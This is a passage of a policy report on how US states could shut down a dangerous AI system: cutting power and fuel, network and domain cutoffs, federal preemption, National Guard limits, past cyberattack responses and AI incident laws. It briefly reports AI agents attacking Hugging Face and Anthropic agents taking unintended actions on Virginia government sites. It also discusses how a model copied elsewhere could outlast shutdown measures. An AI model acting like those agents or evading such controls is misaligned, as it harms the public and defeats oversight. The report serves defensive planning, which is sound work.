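| 100 MW | 7,000 gallons | 48 hours |
| 50 MW | 3,500 gallons | 4 days |
| 20 MW | 1,400 gallons | 10 days |

An operator who wanted to keep one model running could turn off everything else and make its fuel last much longer than the standard figure. Fuel deliveries would extend the time further. At full load, this site would need about 21 tanker trucks a day, which police could easily stop at the gate. In Texas, the governor's emergency power over sales of combustibles would cover diesel.

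A power cut combined with a ban on fuel deliveries would give the operator a deadline of about two days. This would be too slow to stop agents already inside a hospital's network. These measures could matter in a longer dispute with a company that refuses to shut down a dangerous system.

Air pollution permits would do little to stop a data center from running its backup generators. Federal rules limit how long emergency generators may run in normal conditions, but a loss of utility power counts as an emergency, even if a governor caused it.

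Some AI sites have much less protection against power loss. Model training tolerates interruptions better than a hospital's records system does, because engineers save copies of the work as they go and can resume from the last one. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its AI data center in Atlanta had no on-site generation for its AI chips because the grid there was reliable enough. A utility could stop the chips at a site like that within seconds by cutting its power.

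Other sites rely little on the electric utility. When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, it ran largely on portable gas turbines because the local utility could not yet supply enough power. A state could stop such a site only by cutting its gas or shutting down the turbines, and cutting the gas would involve a different company and different rules. Even then, batteries and diesel might keep part of the site running.

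Under Texas's Senate Bill 6, the state's Public Utility Commission can require a new data center beside an existing power plant to cut its electricity use in some emergencies. In a July 2026 order for a site next to a wind farm, the commission decided that a second data center could not stay online while the first was cutting back, Utility Dive reported. A gas producer and a trade group for power companies had warned that the approach would discourage such projects. The conditions were meant to free electricity for the grid, and they do not cover a plant that a company builds only for itself.

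A data center's work can also move to another site. If a model runs at several sites, users would still reach it through the others, and a training run can restart elsewhere if the operator has a saved copy there. Cutting power works best when the system exists in only one place, such as a single research cluster, but officials would need to confirm that with the operator or from its records.

### Wholesale power, retail power and federal emergencies

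The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales between power companies, while states regulate retail sales, local distribution and power plants. The Niskanen Center (2025), a Washington think tank, argued in a court brief that the act preserves state authority over generation and gives the federal government a limited role. FERC does not regulate wholesale markets on most of the Texas grid because very little of its power crosses state lines, but federal reliability standards still apply there.

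Disconnecting a data center is a matter of retail electricity service, so the decision normally belongs to the state. A governor who tried to intervene in the wholesale market would probably lose in court. During California's energy crisis in 2001, Governor Gray Davis used his emergency powers to commandeer two utilities' contracts for wholesale power. A federal appeals court ruled that he could not, because the Federal Power Act left regulation of those contracts to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

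Federal regulators have been taking a larger role in connecting large customers to the grid. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take charge of connecting new loads above 20 MW to the interstate transmission system. His proposal covered connection studies, costs and speed, and offered faster treatment to customers that accept curtailment. That December, FERC ordered PJM, the grid operator for 13 states including Virginia, to write rules for data centers beside power plants. Such rules leave retail sales to the states, but a company connected on federal terms could argue that a state has no right to end the connection.

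The federal energy secretary also has emergency powers. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the secretary can order temporary connections and "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity during a war or a power emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events since 2000 that led to such orders, 23 of them weather-related.

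In January 2026, as a winter storm approached, Wright began using the power on data centers' generators. He wrote to grid operators offering orders that would let them use backup generation. The first order, on January 24, let ERCOT direct data centers and other large customers to run their generators as a last resort before or during the third alert level (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). The Department of Energy estimated that the country had more than 35,000 MW of unused backup generation (Click2Houston, *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources*, 2026). Critics worried about the exhaust from thousands of diesel engines (Wittenberg, *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, 2026).

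The May order for PJM, for example, lasted three days, during a heat wave. It exempted generators that serve hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment, defense sites and similar needs, and it required PJM to report any use of the order within a day. *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* (Zhang, 2026) described the order as permission to curtail data centers. It did allow PJM to reduce the power they draw from the grid, but their computers would keep running on the sites' own power.

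The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists seven backup generation orders for PJM between mid-May and mid-October, covering about 31 days in total. The last ran from October 13 to 16. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how much grid operators had used the generators.

### If Washington orders the power kept on

If Virginia's governor ordered Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, to disconnect a data center and the energy secretary ordered it to keep supplying electricity, a valid federal order would prevail. Section 202(c) expressly covers the "delivery" of electricity, and the Department of Energy already takes a broad view of its authority. The department's *Energy Secretary Secures New England and Texas Grids Amid Winter Storm Fern* describes one of its January orders as letting power plants run "regardless of limits established by environmental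 permits or state law".

The order may well be invalid, though. Outside wartime, the secretary can issue one only in an electricity emergency, and disconnecting a large customer leaves more power for everyone else. The statute does list "other causes" besides shortages, so the department could cite the risk that a sudden loss of demand would destabilize the grid, or the data center's importance to the military. The risk to the grid would justify an orderly reduction, but not continued supply.

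A recent ruling strengthens the state's position. In September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., threw out a May 2025 order in which the department had required a Michigan coal plant to stay open days before it was due to close. The Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) summarizes the holding as limiting section 202(c) to a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. A state's decision to cut off one dangerous customer is a poor fit for that test. *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) reports that the court also said the department's reading of "emergency" invited frequent federal interventions and threatened the stability of the energy market.

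The ruling may not last. The department asked for a rehearing in October, and West Virginia and 12 other states supported it in November.

Even if the ruling stands, a governor's challenge to a federal order would be slow. Almost 16 months passed between the Michigan order and the decision against it, and the department kept the plant open throughout by repeatedly renewing the order. It issued another renewal on November 13, two months after losing. A state challenging an order must normally ask the department to reconsider before going to court. A judge might suspend the order before a final ruling, but a cautious utility would probably obey it until that happened.

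The backup generation orders of 2026 create a less obvious conflict. They would not stop a state from disconnecting a data center, since they exist to move data centers off the grid. But once PJM has told a site to run its generators, the order requires the site to run them, and a governor's order to turn them off would contradict it. The governor could not rely on state pollution limits either, because a company does not violate state environmental law by doing what a section 202(c) emergency order requires (Department of Energy, *Order Granting Rehearing*, 2026). This conflict would be rare, because PJM can give that instruction only when it is close to cutting off customers. If it happened, the governor's best course would be to ask PJM to leave that site out, since the order authorizes PJM to use the generators but does not require it to call on every one.

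## Cutting network connections

An AI system that cannot send data out of its building can do little harm elsewhere, even if it still has power. Cutting the network also leaves the machines running, which preserves the evidence in their memory for investigators. But it can lock out the operator's own engineers. In October 2021 a mistaken command disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another and from the internet. Staff could not fix the fault remotely, so engineers had to get into the buildings, and the company's services were down for about six hours.

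### What isolating a system would take

A large data center usually has several fiber-optic cables, owned by different carriers, that enter the building at different points so that one digging accident cannot cut them all. The biggest AI and cloud companies also have private lines between their sites. To isolate a building, the state would need a list of every line, and probably only the operator has that list.

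Officials could block particular traffic instead of cutting cables. Internet providers can start dropping data going to or from a numeric internet address within minutes, as they do when attackers flood a customer with junk data. A cloud company can suspend the account that runs the system. Companies can also disable a domain name, the readable address (such as example.com) that leads users and software to a server.

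| What to cut | Who controls it | What a state can do | What could keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber links to a building | Carriers, and sometimes the operator | Order carriers in the state to disconnect the site | Copies of the model at other sites |
| Traffic from certain addresses | Internet providers | Ask providers to block it, or seek an order | A system that moves to new addresses |
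| A cloud account | The cloud company | Ask the company, or seek a court order | Copies with another provider |
| A domain name | The companies that sell and manage names | Seek a court order, which works best if the company is in the state | Agents that do not rely on the name |
| Mobile service in an area | Mobile carriers | Ask through a federal process | Almost any AI system |

AI agents normally consult their model at every step, so cutting the model's connection stops them from making new decisions. But malicious software they have already planted on a hospital's computers could keep working.

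To order carriers to disconnect a site, a governor would have to rely on the same general powers that might cover an electric utility, with the same weaknesses in Texas and New York. California, however, has a detailed law on when officials may cut off phone service.

### The BART cutoff and California's rule

In July 2011 a police officer for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the San Francisco region's commuter rail system, shot and killed a homeless man, Charles Hill. Protesters disrupted several stations a week later. When they planned a second protest in August, BART officials turned off mobile service in four stations for three hours, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group. People on the platforms could not make calls, even to 911. BART ran the underground equipment itself, so it did not need the carriers' help.

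In 1966 the Supreme Court of California ruled that police must convince an impartial tribunal that they have probable cause before having a customer's phone service cut off. The case arose after San Francisco's police chief asked the phone company in 1961 to disconnect a club that legally sold horse-racing tips. Under a law based on the same idea, a judge ordered AT&T Mobility in 2008 to disconnect a number used by a business called Have Van-Will Travel. The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) recounted the order when the owner tried to get the number back.

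After the BART cutoff, California legislators extended the idea to cutoffs that affect many people at once. Governor Jerry Brown vetoed their 2012 bill but signed another in 2013, which became section 7908 of the Public Utilities Code. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017) repealed that section and put a revised rule in the Penal Code, starting at section 11470. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* has the same wording for the central ban.

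The law bars any state or local body from interrupting a communication service to prevent crime or protect the public unless a judge approves. The judge must find four things:

- There is probable cause to believe that someone is using or will use the service to break the law.
- Without immediate action there will be serious, direct and immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare.
- The interruption is narrowly tailored to avoid infringing lawful speech and other rights.
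- People will still have ample other ways to communicate.

Officials may act without a judge if someone faces immediate danger of death or great bodily injury, there is no time to get an order, and the case would meet the same four tests. They must then apply for an order within six hours if possible and within 24 hours at the latest. If they take longer than six hours, they must explain the delay under oath. The affected customer can ask a court to restore the service. There is no general exception for a governor's emergency orders.

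For an AI incident, the most important part of the law is its definition of "communication service", which covers only services that connect to the public telephone network and that federal rules require to offer 911 access. The California Law Revision Commission's *Government Interruption of Communication Service* (2015) proposed covering every type of communication service, but legislators chose the narrower definition. That definition excludes a data center's internet lines, so the law neither prohibits officials from cutting those lines nor authorizes it.

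The law would apply if AI agents used telephones. If they flooded a hospital's emergency department with thousands of calls in convincing human voices, police could have the phone company cut off the numbers at once and apply for the order later that day. If the agents were only tricking people out of money, police would need the order first.

### Standard Operating Procedure 303

A state that wants to cut mobile service across an area can use a federal process called Standard Operating Procedure 303. It grew out of a mistake. After the London transit bombings of July 2005, US authorities shut off mobile service in four New York City tunnels without warning the carriers or the public. NSTAC's *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, an account from the president's advisory committee on telecommunications, describes the resulting disorder at a time when people most needed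 to communicate. The committee recommended a single process, and federal officials approved one in March 2006. It works like this:

1. A state's homeland security adviser, or someone the adviser has designated, decides that service should stop in a particular place. The place can be as small as a tunnel or as large as a metropolitan area. Officials at the federal Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can also make the decision.
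2. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center, a joint government and industry office within DHS, which checks that it is genuine.
3. The center asks a set series of questions to test whether the shutdown is necessary.
4. The center notifies the carriers in the area, and they turn off service.
5. When the danger has passed, the center runs a similar process to restore service.

California officials who want an area-wide cutoff must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) either the judge's order or a statement that they intend to seek one. Cal OES then decides whether to ask the federal government to act.

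The government kept most of the procedure secret. EPIC requested it in July 2012, and DHS replied that it could find no such document. DHS found it after EPIC sued in February 2013. A federal judge ordered its release that November, but an appeals court reversed that order in February 2015. The Justice Department's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015) summarizes the appeals court's reasoning that publication could endanger anyone near an unexploded bomb. DHS released a redacted version in July 2015, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

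In a sworn statement to the court, reproduced in the Justice Department's *Joint Appendix* (2014), the DHS official James Holzer called the procedure a "unified voluntary process" for emergencies such as bombs set off by radio. Because it is voluntary, a state cannot use it to force a carrier to act. Officials did not cut phone service in Boston on the day of the 2013 Marathon bombing. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Mother Jones afterward that nobody in Washington or any statehouse could simply press a button to shut off phone service.

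The procedure would do almost nothing against an AI system in a data center, which sends its traffic over fiber, but its safeguards are still worth copying. Holzer warned that criminals who knew the verification methods could impersonate officials and insert themselves into a shutdown. AI can now imitate a specific person's voice, so a carrier that gets a call from someone claiming to be from the governor's office has good reason to hang up and call back on a number it already has.

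### Federal limits

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president wider powers over communications than any governor has. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the president can close or take over radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. The same powers apply to wire communication only if there is a war or a threat of war. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the powers as available in wartime or a national emergency, which is too broad for wire communication.

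Fiber would most likely count as wire, so a president who declared a national emergency over an escaped AI model could use section 706 against transmitters but probably not against the cables carrying its traffic, unless a foreign government was behind the incident. A governor cannot use section 706. The section leaves states' "lawful police regulations" in place except where they may affect government communications, so a governor could not rely on that protection to cut a line that federal agencies were using.

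Section 253 of the same act bars state and local requirements that prohibit a company from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect. States may still impose requirements that are necessary to protect public safety and welfare, as long as they treat competing companies alike. An order to disconnect one attacking site should meet that test if it applies to every carrier serving the site. It is also doubtful that the order would prohibit carriers from providing service, since they could still serve everyone else.

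Section 253 may not cover most of a data center's connections. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* points out that the section protects "telecommunications service", while federal law now classes broadband as an "information service". But a dedicated line leased from a carrier is more likely to count as telecommunications.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would act too late to matter, because it must give notice and take public comment before it overrides a state under section 253. A carrier that objected to a governor's order would do better to ask a federal judge to block it.

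The FCC has nonetheless become more willing to overrule states. On November 20, 2026, it let AT&T end copper phone service at more than 184,000 California locations despite the state's stricter rules on what could replace it (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Preempts California Copper Retirement Rules*). This was the agency's first use of a power to override states that it had claimed earlier that year, and California had sued over that claim in June (Neenan, 2026, *California Mulling its Options After FCC Partially Blocks State Copper Rules*). That dispute is about retiring old networks and does not settle what a state may do in an emergency.

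### Seizing domains and servers

A judge can order companies to disable the domain names and servers an attacker uses, even when nobody knows who the attacker is. Governments and technology companies have refined this method against botnets (networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely) and similar criminal services.

The 2025 operation against Lumma, a program that criminals rented to steal passwords and bank details, is a well-documented example. Infected computers found Lumma's servers through domain names. Microsoft sued on May 13 in federal court in Georgia and used the court's order to have about 2,300 domains seized, suspended or blocked, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer*. The Justice Department seized the central control system, and police agencies in Europe and Japan helped suspend servers there. The partners announced the takedown on May 21. SecurityWeek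 reported that Microsoft had redirected more than 1,300 of the domains to its own systems, so infected computers contacted Microsoft instead of the criminals. Microsoft had counted over 394,000 infected Windows computers in the previous two months.

The government seized two of Lumma's domains on May 19. Lumma's operators gave customers three new ones the next day, and the government seized those on May 21. By July, security researchers reported that Lumma's activity was almost back to its earlier level.

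The eight days from lawsuit to announcement also leave out the preceding investigation, which can take years. The Justice Department announced on November 12, 2026, that it had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized its US domains. The malware had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, according to the department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026).

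AI is shortening this work. In a June 2026 case against two other malware programs, Amadey and StealC, investigators used AI to analyze code in minutes rather than hours or days, according to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026). Microsoft did not know the defendants' names and lists them as "John Does 1-5" in *Amadey-StealC* (2026).

A state attorney general could bring a similar case, and a judge could sign an order within a day if the evidence was ready. It is harder to get an order that binds the company controlling the name. Verisign, which manages every address ending in .com or .net, is based in Virginia, so Virginia's attorney general could ask a local judge for an order that binds it. Other states could sue in federal court there, for instance under the federal computer crime law if the attackers had broken into state computers. States generally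 can't use these orders to cut off addresses that end in another country's code, such as .ru.

A state court order to seize domain names can be blocked on appeal. In 2008 a Kentucky judge ordered the seizure of 141 domain names belonging to online gambling sites. An appeals court blocked the order four months later because the state's law on gambling devices did not cover domain names, and the case was still in the courts in 2010. Before seeking such an order, an attorney general should send the evidence to the companies that sold the domain names, since many suspend malicious ones under their own terms.

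The effect of seizing a domain name depends on how the AI system communicates. If criminals direct their agents through a server that the agents find by its domain name, seizing that name could stop the attack, at least until the criminals register another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face connected outward, so seizing OpenAI's domain names would have cut off its customers but probably not the agents.

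### The cost of a broad cutoff

If officials cannot identify the right building or account, they might consider cutting network connections to a whole city. An accidental outage in February 2024 gives some idea of the harm this could do. An error in a network update took down AT&T's mobile service across the country for at least 12 hours. The FCC found that the outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to 911. Federal rules require most providers to report any mobile outage of 30 minutes or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters*.

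Cutting internet service as well would hurt hospitals that keep patient records in the cloud, the kind of harm officials would be trying to prevent. Residents would lose access to news and official warnings, and the state would block a great deal of lawful speech. Because so much of the country's data passes through Northern Virginia, a cutoff there would also disrupt services in states whose governors had no say in the decision.

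Cutting network connections across a wide area would disrupt the public more than an AI system that also ran in other states, and would barely affect one that had copied itself abroad. A broad cutoff could slow only a system whose copies were all in the affected area, and by the time officials knew that, they would probably know enough to disconnect a single building instead.

Disconnecting one building makes sense if the system runs nowhere else, the operator will not or cannot stop it, and the carriers can identify every line into the building. Officials should ask the carriers to keep the building's phones working and to leave the operator's engineers one monitored connection for shutting the system down.

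## What states have done in cyberattacks

States have more experience helping victims of cyberattacks than stopping the computers that carry them out. Governors and mayors have declared emergencies over cyberattacks since 2018, mostly to pay for recovery and bring in help. In seven prominent cases between 2018 and August 2026, no official appears to have ordered a private company to disconnect its systems or shut down.

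### Seven attacks

In all seven cases, the attackers were seeking money or suspected of doing so. Most used ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment to unlock them.

| Victim | Attack discovered | Time to declaration | Known cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado transportation department | February 21, 2018 | 8 days | Up to about $1.5 million | About 4 weeks to restore most systems |
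| Louisiana school districts | July 2019 | About 3 days | Unclear | Weeks |
| More than 20 Texas local governments | August 16, 2019 | State emergency response began the same day | $2.5 million ransom demand, refused | About a week until state teams could leave |
| Colonial Pipeline | May 7, 2021 | 3 to 4 days, depending on the state | $4.4 million ransom, about half later recovered | 5 days to restart, 8 to return to normal |
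| St. Paul, Minnesota | July 25, 2025 | 4 days | Unclear | More than a month for some services |
| State of Nevada | August 24, 2025 | Apparently none | At least $1.5 million | 28 days |
| Suisun City, California | August 7, 2026 | 29 hours | No figure from the city | 46 days to reopen all of City Hall, longer for the network |

The costs are not comparable because some figures include only overtime and contractors, and the Colonial figure leaves out what drivers and businesses lost in the fuel shortage.

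Colorado's governor, John Hickenlooper, was the first to declare a state emergency over a cyberattack. Staff had put a temporary server on the internet without the usual protections, and attackers got in within about two days. The transportation department turned off about 2,000 computers and began cleaning them. Eight days later the malware became active again, and Hickenlooper issued the declaration. The declaration brought in the National Guard and the state's emergency managers, who knew little about malware but could organize shifts and set priorities for exhausted technical staff.

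In Louisiana, Governor John Bel Edwards declared an emergency after attacks on three school districts. The districts could then get help from the National Guard, the state police and the state's technology office. Few rural school systems could have afforded to buy such help.

The Texas attack is the closest of the seven to what people fear from AI, because the attackers hit more than 20 towns and agencies on the same morning. They got in through a contractor that managed the victims' computers remotely. The state raised its emergency operations center to its second-highest level. It had fewer specialists than victims, so it sent teams first to the places that had lost essential services.

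Colonial Pipeline is the only private company on the list. It carried about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel. The company shut down its own pipeline within about an hour of finding the ransom note, before any governor was involved. The malware had reached its business computers, and the company feared it would spread to the equipment that ran the pipeline. Drivers then emptied filling stations across the Southeast. North Carolina's governor declared an emergency on May 10 to deal with the shortage, and the governors of Georgia and Virginia did the same on May 11.

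St. Paul shut down its network within days of noticing the intruders. The mayor declared a local emergency on July 29, and Governor Tim Walz called out the National Guard the same day because the attack had exceeded the city's capacity to respond. St. Paul refused to pay the ransom, and the attackers published 43 gigabytes of stolen data. About 3,500 city employees had to reset their passwords in person, which took three days.

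An intruder had been inside Nevada's state network since May 2025 when staff discovered the attack in August. The attack disrupted more than 60 agencies. The state recovered without paying a ransom, relying largely on outside firms already under contract. Those existing contracts are probably why it could manage without an emergency declaration.

Suisun City, a small city northeast of San Francisco, lost its 911 routing, police and fire dispatch, and records at about 5:45 a.m. on August 7. It shut down its whole network to contain the malware and preserve evidence, and Solano County's dispatch center took over its emergency calls. The city council declared an emergency at a special meeting at 11 a.m. the next day (Suisun City, *Cybersecurity Incident Updates*, 2026). The attackers made demands, which the council planned to consider at another meeting on August 11 (Jones, *‘Our records are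 hostage’*, 2026). From August 18, residents could pay water bills at City Hall, but only by cash or check. All departments reopened on September 22, though the mayor warned that the network might need several more months (CBS News, *Suisun City fully reopens City Hall weeks after malware incident*).

### What the declarations changed

Suisun City said its declaration let it get emergency support quickly and recover its costs. In 2023 Hayward, California, gave a similar explanation in *Hayward City Council to hold special meeting in response to cybersecurity incident*, adding that a declaration made it easier to reassign employees and buy equipment. These powers help a city recover, but they don't help it act against the attacker.

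The waivers after the Colonial shutdown affected private businesses more, but they loosened rules. Governors let tanker trucks carry heavier loads, and Georgia suspended its fuel tax. Drivers could also work longer hours. Federal rules limit interstate drivers' hours, and the US Department of Transportation had already relaxed that limit for 17 states and Washington, D.C., on May 9. A governor's declaration can now also suspend the federal limit for up to two weeks for drivers bringing relief. The main new burden on businesses was the ban on price gouging.

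A governor could use the same kind of waiver if an AI incident stopped a pipeline, port or drug distributor. The waiver would ease the effects while engineers worked on the cause.

In these seven cyberattacks, officials had no reason to order a shutdown because the victims owned the infected machines and turned them off themselves, sometimes at great expense, to end the attack. The attackers' own computers were out of reach. In an AI incident, the machines that need to stop may belong to an out-of-state company that does not believe its system is responsible. These cases provide almost no guidance on what a governor would do in that situation.

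### The National Guard on someone else's network

Guard members serve under three legal arrangements, which determine who commands them and who pays.

| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Likely use in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | Helping a city, hospital or utility recover |
| Federally funded duty (Title 32 of the U.S. Code) | Governor | Federal government | The same work, if the Pentagon agrees to fund it |
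| Federal service (Title 10) | President | Federal government | Defending military or other federal networks |

State active duty is the quickest way to call up the National Guard because the governor needs no one else's approval. Federally funded duty saves the state money, and the federal government paid for much of the Guard's pandemic work this way while governors kept command. But the Pentagon must approve that funding for an emergency mission, which may take longer than a weekend.

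The Guard has roughly 4,000 cyber specialists, spread unevenly across the country. The Army Guard maintains a small defensive team in every state, typically about ten soldiers, and some states also have larger Army or Air Force units. Many members do similar work in civilian life, so a governor who calls them up may take them away from a bank, a utility or a software company that needs them at the same time.

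Guard cyber units generally need the owner's permission to work on a private network. Under a Defense Department policy dating from 2016, Guard members on federally funded duty may coordinate with, train, advise and assist outside organizations in connection with their own training, once they have an agreement with the network's owner. On state active duty, they follow state law and the governor's orders, but federal computer crime law still bars anyone from entering a computer without authorization. That law exempts the authorized work of law enforcement agencies, but a Guard cyber unit is not ordinarily one. Federal wiretap law lets officials monitor a hacker's traffic on a victim's network only with permission from the owner or a court.

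The Guard could enter a hospital's network with the hospital's consent. To enter an AI developer's network, it would need the developer's consent or would have to be supporting police who had a warrant. A governor might argue that an emergency order is sufficient authorization, but no court has ruled on that, and a commander would be unwise to test it without legal advice. A governor's order alone also would not make it lawful for the Guard to break into the attackers' servers.

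A developer that had lost control of its own machines and wanted help would readily consent. But the soldiers train on ordinary business and industrial networks and would know little about the software that runs a large AI cluster. They could watch the connections leaving the site or help its neighbors while the developer's engineers did the specialized work.

### When the president can take the Guard away

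Section 12406 of Title 10 lets the president call the Guard into federal service when there is an invasion or a rebellion, or when the president cannot execute federal law with "the regular forces".

President Trump used that section in June 2025 to take control of about 4,000 California Guard members over Governor Newsom's objection, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. A federal judge ruled the order unlawful within a week. An appeals court put that ruling on hold, finding that judges may review such a decision but must defer heavily to the president.

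The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of the president's power in *Trump v. Illinois* on December 23, 2025, when it refused to let the administration deploy the Guard around Chicago. The administration had read "regular forces" to include civilian officers, such as immigration agents. The majority thought the phrase probably meant the regular military. On that reading, the president would have to show that the Army could lawfully execute the laws but was unable to. Such situations are rare because the Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps federal troops out of law enforcement. The decision was preliminary, but Trump announced on December 31 that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

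On that reading, a president would struggle to use section 12406 to take over a state's response to a runaway AI system. No court has decided whether a foreign government's cyberattack can be an "invasion".

Other laws give the president more discretion. The Insurrection Act allows the use of troops, including the Guard, against rebellion and some obstructions of federal law, and courts have traditionally let the president judge whether those conditions exist. In a nationwide AI incident, the president would more likely declare a national emergency and then call reserve forces, including the Guard, to active duty for up to two years. Military networks would probably be under attack too, and the Pentagon would want the same few specialists that governors had just sent to hospitals. A state whose plan depends on its Guard cyber unit therefore needs a substitute, such as a contract with a private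 security firm.

Guard members under the governor's command can support police work as far as state law allows. Once in federal service, they come under the Posse Comitatus Act, which would complicate any role in searching a data center.

### California's program and Virginia's plan

California announced its preparations three days after the attack on Suisun City. The California governor's office's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026) lists three duties for state agencies:

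- The California Cybersecurity Integration Center must set up an AI Cyber Defense Program that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents.
- Agencies must give local governments and operators of critical infrastructure more access to advanced defenses, including AI tools.
- Every state agency must name an AI Cybersecurity Officer.

The California governor's announcement set no deadlines and gave the state no new power over AI companies. Hernandez (2026), in *New California AI Cyber Defense Program*, calls it an executive order, but the governor's office presented it as a set of instructions building on the governor's 2023 and 2026 orders.

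A section of the California Government Code, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the California Cybersecurity Integration Center to write an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook by January 1, 2027, so that AI companies and security teams can share information about threats. The California Department of Technology's *CA Defending at Speed of AI Implementation Guide*, published in June 2026, divides agencies' defensive work into steps for the first 30, 90 and 365 days. It describes that work as a foundation rather than a complete defense.

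The center is well placed for the job because its members already include the agencies that would respond. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* lists the technology department, the highway patrol and the state's military department, which oversees the Guard. In an emergency, the people reading the attack logs would work in the same place as those who can send soldiers or police.

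Virginia issued a directive on cyberattacks after AI agents used a state website. In October Anthropic disclosed that some of its agents had taken unintended actions on government sites and had sent fake public records requests through a Virginia Department of Education page. Governor Spanberger said the state understood that no sensitive information had been accessed. On October 23 she signed Executive Directive 6. According to the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026), the directive requires the secretary of public safety and homeland security to write a statewide plan for preventing and responding to cyberattacks, and creates a Cyber Consortium of emergency managers, agencies, universities and companies.

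The directive orders an independent review of weaknesses in the state's data systems (Potomac Local News, *Virginia orders plans to address artificial intelligence cyber threats*, 2026). It also calls for regular briefings with AI companies, which the secretary will hold with a task force that Spanberger created in September. *Executive Order 22 (2026)* (Governor of Virginia, 2026) describes the task force as "rapid-response". The state will also study the risks of AI systems that improve themselves (Fox-Sowell, *Virginia governor orders statewide plan to address AI cyberattacks*, 2026). Spanberger's announcement gave no due date for the plan.

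The briefings may be the most useful part. In July, several days passed before anyone connected the attack on Hugging Face with OpenAI's tests. An official who already meets the security staff of each large developer could send them all the same evidence within minutes and ask whether the traffic was theirs. Virginia would have to insist on named contacts who must answer at night, because quarterly presentations would not be enough.

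### Many victims at once

Solano County could answer Suisun City's 911 calls because the county's own dispatch center was working. If AI agents attacked every dispatch center in the region at the same time, that arrangement would fail, and similar ones elsewhere might too. States can borrow staff from each other through their mutual aid compact, but a state that is under attack itself will not lend its specialists.

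Attacks on several local governments have already overlapped. Lancaster, Ohio, took its computers offline on August 6, a day before Suisun City did, and had not fully recovered by August 28 (Topping, 2026, *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline*). Its 911, water and phone systems kept working. SC Media's *Suisun City, Calif. grapples with cyber incident amid rise in attacks* (2026) mentions similar attacks on Coweta, Oklahoma, and Washburn County, Wisconsin. Newsom's announcement also cites a federal warning about a suspected Iranian operation against more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota. No public evidence shows that AI agents ran any of these attacks, or that one group was behind them all. The attacks do show that many small governments are weakly defended, which matters more if attackers no longer need a skilled person for each target.

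A state could quickly run out of specialists in a larger attack. Suppose AI agents encrypt the systems of 100 towns in one weekend, each town needs four specialists for two weeks, and the state can find 80 from its Guard, agencies and contractors. It could help 20 towns at a time, and the last group would wait eight weeks for help. Texas could visit every victim of the 2019 attack within days because there were only 20-odd, most of them small.

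Defenders will have AI too. Hugging Face used it to analyze the July attack, and the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that supports state and local governments, began testing AI tools with OpenAI in September. Such tools could shorten the search for how the intruders got in. They will probably help less with the slow parts of recovery, such as rebuilding servers from backups and resetting thousands of employees' passwords in person.

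Federal help may be shrinking at the same time. California's announcement says the administration's proposed 2027 budget would cut the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main federal civilian cyber defense agency, by about $707 million. A center that monitored local governments' networks for free lost its federal funding in late 2025 and now charges for its services. Newsom has political reasons to stress the cuts, but a small city that cannot pay for monitoring will probably take longer to notice an attack.

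The Texas case also suggests a better use of scarce specialists. All of those victims shared one contractor, so finding the contractor mattered more than examining any single town's computers. Victims of an AI-run attack might likewise share one developer's model, one cloud account, or one weakness in common software. In an attack on 100 towns, a state could collect and compare logs from the first ten victims to find the shared source. It could then ask the developer, the cloud company or a judge to stop the attack while the other 90 towns disconnected whatever was exposed. This requires victims to report within hours. A declaration can encourage prompt reporting, but few small towns have practiced it.

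A local declaration need not cause much delay. Suisun City waited for its council to meet, but California cities can authorize an official to proclaim a local emergency immediately and have the council ratify it within seven days. Hayward used this procedure in 2023.

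## Incident reports and shutdown orders written for AI

In July 2026 officials could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face because they didn't know whose system was responsible. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that can make developers tell the state about incidents sooner. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, describes the three laws as centered on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. California's departing governor and his successor now also want a power to shut down dangerous models.

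### What California developers must report

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). It counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
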